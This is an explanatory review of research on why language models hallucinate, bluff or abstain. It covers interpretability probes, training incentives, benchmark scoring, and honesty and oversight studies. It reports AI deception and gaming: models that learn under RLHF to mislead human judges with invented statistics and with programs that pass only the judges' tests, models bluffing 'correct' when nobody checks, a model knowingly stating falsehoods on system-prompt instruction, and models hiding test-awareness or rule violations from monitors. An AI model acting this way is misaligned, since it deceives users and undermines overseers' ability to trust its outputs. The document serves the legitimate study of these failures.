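Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier truth probes, including the method of Burns and colleagues, and found that they could be tracking something other than truth. Probes that did well on ordinary statements did much worse on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method of Burns and colleagues sometimes met its training goal almost perfectly while its accuracy was barely above chance. This can happen because many properties hold for a statement but not for its opposite. One is "most people would say this", which would satisfy the training goal just as well as truth.

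In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated the problem by adding a random word, such as "banana" or "shed", to the end of each text. The probes learned to detect the word instead of the right answer. When the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes could learn to detect her opinion.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer a partial answer in *Truth is Universal*. They found that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on statements without negation mixes the two directions and makes errors on negated statements. Separating the directions gave about 94% accuracy in classifying simple statements as true or false.

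A probe can also seem to find something in a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Under a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues warn that probing and several related methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, and argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

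Even a perfect truth probe for simple facts that most models have learned, such as which country Paris is in, would not settle whether a model can tell if it knows an answer. An assistant has to recognise when it never learned a fact, such as somebody's birthday, and there may then be no stored fact for the probe to detect.

### How familiar names switch off "I can't answer"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this more directly in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using Google's open Gemma 2 models. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown, based on whether a model could correctly recall facts about them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features responded mainly to known entities, and others mainly to unknown ones.

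When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat model declined to answer questions about entities it knew, and when they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about entities it didn't know. The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to the new behaviour of declining.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are on by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it said it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially turned on the "known entity" features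 for Batkin, Claude replied that he plays chess.

The default also failed without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off "can't answer", but Claude didn't know his papers well enough to name one. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. On this account, the riskiest questions are about people the model has heard of but knows little about.

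That explanation depends on a method that the researchers said gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why a model answers anyway

A model can't rely on familiarity alone to tell whether it knows the answer, because a question can be full of familiar names and still have no answer, such as "Which country will host the 2050 Olympics?" In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters handle unanswerable questions.

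A model gives a score to every possible first word of its reply. One way to measure whether it will answer is to take the highest score for an ordinary opening word and subtract the highest score for a word that starts an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about which questions had answers. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% between models.

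To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues added an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between words, and to each MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each position. They adjusted the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, then adjusted them twice more, once while pushing every gate to open and once while pushing every gate to close. Parts whose gates did not move the way they were pushed were important to the decision. These were only about 5% of the parts in a typical model.

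The parts that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than the parts that promote abstention, and the later abstention signal was often too weak to overcome the tendency to answer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the failure as one of control, not knowledge. Moderately strengthening the abstention parts reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even when the researchers strengthened these parts a thousandfold, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

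Removing the parts of the circuit that promote answering flipped far more decisions from abstaining to answering than the other way. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which those parts push the models to answer and weaker parts hold them back, because removing them should then have made the models abstain more. The information is also present outside the circuit. A small classifier that read only the circuit's parts reached an AUROC of 0.86, but one that read the same number of random parts from elsewhere still averaged about 0.76.

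Nguyen and colleagues' account seems to conflict with the one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's default is "can't answer", which familiarity switches off, while the smaller models gradually come to favour answering and correct this late. Both accounts may be right, since the models and the questions differ. "Olympics" is a familiar word, so a default like Haiku's might already be off before the model detects that the question is about 2050.

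The three main datasets also leave out questions that have an answer the model hasn't learned, such as an obscure person's birthday. Two of them ask about supplied texts that lack the necessary information, and the third contains questions with no definitive answer.

### Turning activity into text

Features and gates take specialists a long time to interpret, so researchers at Anthropic have tried to translate activations directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so leaving something important out of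 the description should make the match worse.

The descriptions became more informative over training in all three Claude models tested. In Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model registered that it was in a test but didn't mention it. If the same method could reveal that a model didn't recognise a name despite answering confidently, it would be very useful for detecting guesses.

However, it would need careful checking. The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, but doesn't directly reward accuracy. The describer is also a language model, so it can presumably write something plausible and false about an activation, just as it can about a birthday. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods for this sort of reason.

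*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Such tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motivation is that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This gives a reader of the visible reasoning fewer chances to notice a doubt. But the monitors are mainly meant to catch misbehaviour, and one that catches a model hiding a rule violation won't necessarily detect when the model is guessing a date.

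### Errors that give no warning

Suppose a model has learned a popular superstition as fact and repeats it in all ten replies. The replies form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows well. Asking the model to rate its answer may not help either, because the rating draws on the same faulty information. The subject is probably familiar to the model too, so the "can't answer" features stay off.

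Filtering out inconsistent answers can make the remaining errors harder to notice. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 30 wrong, 20 of them inconsistently and 10 consistently, while all its right answers are consistent. A perfect detector of inconsistency would flag the 20, leaving 80 answers, 10 of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 30% to 12.5%, but a user who takes the absence of a flag as proof would accept those 10 wrong answers.

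Semantic entropy also did badly in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, with an average AUROC of about 0.53 across the ten models, barely better than chance. The task was to separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' task was to separate wrong answers from right ones. A model can give the same stock reply to an unanswerable question every time, and correctly abstaining ten times in a row also counts as perfect agreement. Checking whether several different models agreed did better, at about 0.67, though models trained on similar text can share a misconception.

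A model can make a confident error even when it has the right information. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong, with high certainty, after a small change to the prompt. Neither the model's confidence nor its stored knowledge would have revealed these mistakes.

### Knowing the answer and saying something else

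A model can also give a false answer because the prompt gives it a reason to. Richard Ren and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, designed a test for this in *The MASK Benchmark*. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example by telling it to handle publicity for a notorious failed festival and then asking whether the festival was a fraud. Other prompts contain neutral questions about the same fact. If the neutral answers are consistent, MASK treats them as the model's "belief", meaning only what it reliably answers without pressure, and counts a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie.

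MASK scores accuracy separately from honesty, by comparing the model's belief with the facts. If a model's neutral answer is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, repeating "Sydney" under pressure counts as honest, though wrong, and switching to "Canberra" counts as dishonest. Richard Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A model with a high MASK honesty score can still hallucinate, since it can sincerely repeat an error. It can also score well by dodging the question, because MASK doesn't count evasion as a lie.

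Claude Mythos Preview was honest in this sense on 95.4% of prompts, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate for Mythos 5.1 than for any other Claude model since Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested only Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

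The decline came from Mythos 5.1 following the system prompt, the background instructions that a business gives an assistant, more readily. When told to, it wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. It recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but complied because it judged the response to be low-harm. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because the model had already identified the right answer.

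Some of these cases look more like acting than lying. A novelist who writes a conspiracy theorist's speech isn't deceiving readers, because they know it is fiction. The comparison holds only if users also know the model is playing a role, and they usually can't see the system prompt. The model's reasoning won't always reveal the role either, since Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

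Results also depend on which kind of honesty a test measures. In Anthropic's automated audit, a large set of simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. It was less likely to invent file contents or claim to have finished work it hadn't.

Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit is useful here, though it doesn't support a single verdict on chat models. A liar has to keep track of the truth to depart from it, and Mythos 5.1 identified the moon-landing claim as false before making it. "Bullshit" better describes the plausible meanings that the assistants invented for PGGB.

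## Why does later training leave models guessing?

A base model guesses because it imitates text. Developers could change this in post-training, where they choose the examples and rewards, by using the partial information a model has about its own ignorance to teach it when to abstain. But each stage of post-training can also teach a model to bluff, meaning to give a confident answer it has no basis for, even when every trainer is honest and every example is correct.

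### Demonstrations of facts the model doesn't have

In a 2023 talk reported by the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman used two examples to explain a problem with training on demonstrations. The first asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model already knows this, the example teaches it to state what it knows. The second asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer *Solo*. If the base model never learned of that film, the example teaches it to produce a title anyway. Both answers are true, and a trainer can't tell which example does harm because that depends on what the model knows, as OpenAI noted when it launched ChatGPT.

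Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that, in the second case, the model might just memorise that *Solo* goes with that question, which is harmless but helps with only one question. Developers want the model to generalise, but generalising from this example means learning to make up answers. Goldberg adds that training a small model on a larger one's answers has the same flaw, because the two have learned different facts. The small model learns to invent answers that only the larger model knew, and may learn to withhold facts that only the small model knew.

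Gao (2021) makes an earlier version of the argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointing out that an expert who already has a piece of information doesn't ask for it. A model that imitates the expert asks just as rarely, even when it lacks the information. It guesses instead, then continues as confidently as if it had looked the answer up, without marking the guess in its output.

Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One pointed to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than base models and less than models trained further on human ratings. The reader was right to complain about the lack of evidence at the time, but the paper doesn't refute Schulman's argument, which is about facts the model has to remember. The InstructGPT figures count invented details in tasks where the prompt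 supplied the information, such as summarising a text.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) experimented with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short questions about places, people and organisations. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

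The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Unknown examples did little harm until the model had learned them. With a half-and-half mixture, test accuracy was 43.0% when training stopped at the best moment and 38.8% when it continued until the model had learned every example. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much damage as learning a known one did good. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on well-known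 facts. The damage also spread to kinds of questions not in the training set, so teaching the model where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

The researchers also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". Of 100 test questions, the ordinary model got 43 right and 57 wrong. The retrained one got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and abstained on the other 41 or so. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered. So the model learned either to guess or to abstain from the same training questions, depending on the answers the researchers attached to them, though the model that abstained got about 7 fewer test questions right.

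That experiment tested one model on one-line questions, but the effect seems to be general. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found it in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 took the findings into account and kept their demonstrations consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

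It is less clear whether Schulman's explanation is right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Llama models, where accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned new ones. They then taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million random labels cut it by no more than 4. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the labels became more like names. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, realistic names and random labels should have done equal damage.

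Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with similar stored ones. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model is more likely to put Milan there too. Keeping the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy cut the loss of stored facts from about 15 points to 2.

That is good evidence about why models forget, but Schulman wasn't quite describing forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Schulman's example was a question the model never could have answered. A study by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, is more relevant to his example. It found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its response resembles those given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses were confident, the model's answer will be too. Forgetting and this kind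 of imitation are probably both real.

### What raters reward

In the next stage, a model writes its own answers and people rate them. This avoids the mismatch between what the trainer knows and what the model knows, but introduces another between what developers want and what they get. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes the method as a chain of approximations, in which raters' opinions stand in for good answers and the reward model stands in for the raters. Each step can widen the gap. In the talk on truthfulness, he said that human approval amounts to "what's convincing, what sounds right".

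*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the answers that raters had chosen with the ones they had rejected. It found that raters slightly preferred plain statements to ones with phrases that express certainty, and that they marked down hedging. A reward model showed the same pattern more strongly, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and lower still for hedged ones. The safest style for a wrong answer is therefore a plain statement, which is how the assistants explained PGGB.

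Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a major ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with this warning than without it, but all five scored it lower. Adding the warning to the right answer instead reduced the models' accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

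Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's activations that corresponds to hedging and removed it. With it removed, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions where it had ranked them wrongly. The reward models apparently contained some usable information about their own reliability, which a bias against hedging had masked.

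A dislike of hedging affects how an answer sounds, but human feedback can also change what a model argues. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters by the usual method and had people judge their output before and after training. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

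For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
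|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the first, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both times, spending slightly longer on the later programs and writing slightly more tests. The models had become more persuasive. They invented more credible statistics and quotations, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests that judges tended to write. One passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the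 program the model wrote before training.

The conditions made it easier for the models to mislead the judges. Few people can read a passage of that length in three minutes, so the judges had to rely heavily on the argument. More time or expertise might have reduced the effect. But ratings for commercial models often come from people who spend even less time, and nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the ratings caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

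### What happened to GPT-4's calibration

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers it got right, called the expected calibration error, was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training.

A small calculation shows why rewards can do this without anyone preferring overconfidence. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the model answers A. In pretraining, the average penalty is

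−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* is exactly 0.6, so the model is calibrated. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

which is largest when *q* is 1. The model learns to give A every time, with 100% confidence, and is right 60% of the time.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, so it doesn't reach this extreme. Some of the damage is also superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that flattening all of a trained model's probabilities by the same amount largely restored its calibration. Training had preserved the ranking of more and less certain answers but made their probabilities too high. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for describing current models.

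### One point for the right answer, nothing for anything else

Automatic rewards can also encourage guessing, even though they should avoid human raters' weakness for rhetoric. A program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is *p*, while the reward for abstaining is always 0. OpenAI's preprint proves that under such a scheme abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

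The effect on training is easiest to see in GRPO, a widely used method. The model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and that out of eight attempts, one guess is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average is 1/8, or 0.125. The right guess scores 0.875 above it, so the model becomes more likely to answer that way. The wrong answers and the abstentions all score 0.125 below it, so training discourages both equally. If none of the eight is right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Abstentions never score above the average, so training never reinforces them.

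The pressure to guess is greatest where guesses sometimes succeed. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, while a random guess at a long calculation is almost never right. Goldberg and Gao both expected reinforcement learning to stop models from bluffing, since made-up answers would earn bad scores. That only works if a made-up answer scores worse than an abstention, and in this training they score the same.

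### Did reasoning training make models bluff more?

Since late 2024, developers have used rewards of this kind to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI tested three of these models on PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures, which they had to answer without looking anything up. The results caused some alarm. According to the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the older model o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. Its successor o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%.

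OpenAI calls the second figure the hallucination rate, but it appears to be the share of all questions answered wrongly, which this report calls the error rate. If so, o1 left 37% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, and o3 only 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1 and 17 more wrong. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result partly to its size, because small models know less about the world.

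These numbers don't prove that the reward was responsible, because the models differed in other ways too. Controlled comparisons provide better evidence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call tools that weren't available. This happened even when the models were trained only on school mathematics, without tools, which suggests that they had learned a general habit of always producing something. AbstentionBench compared two pairs of models and found that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average.

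Yin and colleagues found that tool hallucination also rose when they turned on reasoning through the prompt, without further training, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. Long reasoning may itself give a model more chances to reach an unsupported answer, for instance by supplying a missing assumption and later treating it as fact.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer hasn't helped much. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, stating the penalty and allowing them to abstain. They almost never abstained, and their accuracy hardly changed with the penalty. At high penalties, they scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

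But reasoning sometimes helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't produce at once, according to work that Kaplan and colleagues cite. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reported that the reasoning version made 65% fewer errors per factual claim than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. Since both are reasoning models, reasoning training can't have made the rise in errors from o1 to o3 unavoidable. Ravikumar, who blames the incentives more than most, also accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models. Most likely, rewarding right answers encourages guessing, and developers can counteract this if they choose to.

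### Answers no grader can check

For many requests nobody has the right answer, although everything so far has assumed that somebody does, at least in principle. A grader can check a sum, but not whether a historian's interpretation is sound or whether a program is completely free of bugs.

The last of these makes a good experiment, because only one of the two possible answers is hard to check. If a model says a program is buggy and gives an input that makes it fail, a computer can run the program and confirm it. If the model says the program is correct, no number of tests can fully confirm that. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models with a reward of *b* for saying "correct", which nobody checked, and *r* for a failing input that worked. On a buggy program, the bluff always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* only if the input works, which happens with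 probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. Honesty should pay when

*pr*/*b* > 1

Before training, one model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a working input and a bluff each earn 1 point, an attempt earns 0.735 points on average and a bluff earns 1, so training teaches the model to call buggy programs correct. For honest attempts to earn more on average, the reward for a working input, *r*, must be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for a bluff, *b*. Across seven setups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

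Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on whether the checker was real. In a control condition, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest attempts at random, regardless of whether they worked, and kept the average reward at its starting level. On one of the logic tasks, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, all four runs with the real checker shifted towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. All four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. With a real checker, the model's attempts earn more reward as they improve, so honesty can prevail if this happens before bluffs replace the attempts.

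Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy. Even a ratio just above 1 can look like a failure at first. Many programs are correct, and rewarding the model for saying so also makes it call buggy ones correct. On code, honesty fell almost to zero before it recovered. After a collapse on one of the logic tasks, the model no longer gave the right answer, but a probe that the researchers had fitted before training could still read it from the model's activations.

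Mathematics is the main exception. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof and rejects it if there is a gap, however persuasive it sounds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) learned from these checks, not from human opinions of its proofs. A model can guess that the answer to a problem is 7, but it can't realistically guess a complete formal proof. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. But the checks provide a source of truth, which OpenAI said in 2022 was missing from ChatGPT's training.

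### Debate and trained critics

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, described the general problem in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as supervising a yes-or-no task without the labels. One option is to train on questions people can judge and hope that the behaviour carries over to questions they can't. He said this needs testing and that many people were sceptical, as he once was.

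Another option is to make the judge's job easier. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from the same collection of passages as Wen and colleagues. Only the debaters could see the passage, but the judges could tell which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate, and a weaker model acting as judge reached 76%, compared with 48%.

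Wen and colleagues built one of their reward models from judgments collected in that study, yet their single advocate learned to mislead people. An opponent and verified quotations may explain the different result, though Khan and colleagues' judges also had no three-minute limit. A larger limitation is that each passage contained the answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but that results were mixed on other tasks, where the judge could have answered directly. If neither debater knows the fact, as with an unrecorded birthday, a debate can only show which guess sounds better.

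Critics are models trained to find faults in an answer before a person rates it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them, then trained a model to write critiques that people rated highly. People preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that models had made naturally. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks other than coding.

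The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so people and the critic did better together than either did alone. But the critic was also trained with human ratings, and a convincing false criticism can fool a rater just as a convincing false answer can. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

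## How should right, wrong and withheld answers be scored?

Like training rewards, benchmark scores shape a model, because developers use them to choose between training data, methods and finished models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The headline score is usually accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

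### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose two models take a test on 3,650 birthdays that neither has learned. One abstains every time and gets an accuracy of zero. The other always guesses a date, gets about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and scores higher.

If a test gives credit only for right answers, any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining, as with right-or-nothing rewards in training. According to the OpenAI preprint, web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing useful.

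Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is. In 2025 they examined ten influential benchmarks drawn from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH
- BBH and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software
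- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even on this scale, an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, so a bluff can earn credit even when it's wrong.

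The ten tests are a selection of prominent ones, not a random sample. One of the leaderboards belongs to HELM, a much larger project that also includes questions where "I don't know" is the right answer. One such question asks who probably planted a bomb, given only the religions of two people seen running away. But the test containing that question isn't on HELM's flagship leaderboard.

At least one prominent ranking has changed since the survey. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, added a test of factual knowledge to its main index, with accuracy and hallucination rate each counting for 6.25% of the total. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists the weights as 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

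### How a penalty sets the confidence threshold

Taking points off for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess blindly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

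The confidence threshold, *t*, depends only on the penalty. With no penalty it is zero, which is why accuracy rewards every guess.

| Penalty *L* | Confidence threshold *t* | Average score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The OpenAI preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint. Its formula, *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

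The idea predates chat models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input. Later work usually states the rule with losses instead of points. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*, the system should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. This matches the points version when *c* = 1/(1 + *L*), so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving an abstention a quarter of the loss of an error.

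A model can follow Chow's rule without estimating precisely how likely its answer is to be right. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above the 80% threshold. A poorly calibrated model can still make the right decision every time if its errors never move a probability across that threshold.

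A test can also reward abstaining instead of penalising errors. Under this scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure, just as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. According to the preprint, several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE have used one scheme or the other, and such exams explain their scoring in the instructions.

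### SimpleQA

Much of the evidence on scoring comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues designed at OpenAI to measure whether models "know what they know" (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The questions are closed-book, so a model answers from what it learned in training.

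Paid trainers wrote the SimpleQA questions, each of which had to have a single answer that wouldn't change over time. The trainer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two trainers disagreed. This selection makes SimpleQA much harder than the factual questions people typically ask, so an error rate of 50% on it doesn't mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

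To check the answer key, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and 56 answers didn't match it. Wei and colleagues reviewed these by hand and attributed 15 to grading mistakes, 13 to the trainer's own errors and 28 to faults in the questions, such as asking for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. They therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, which makes small differences between models near the top of the scale hard to interpret.

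A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

### What each metric measures

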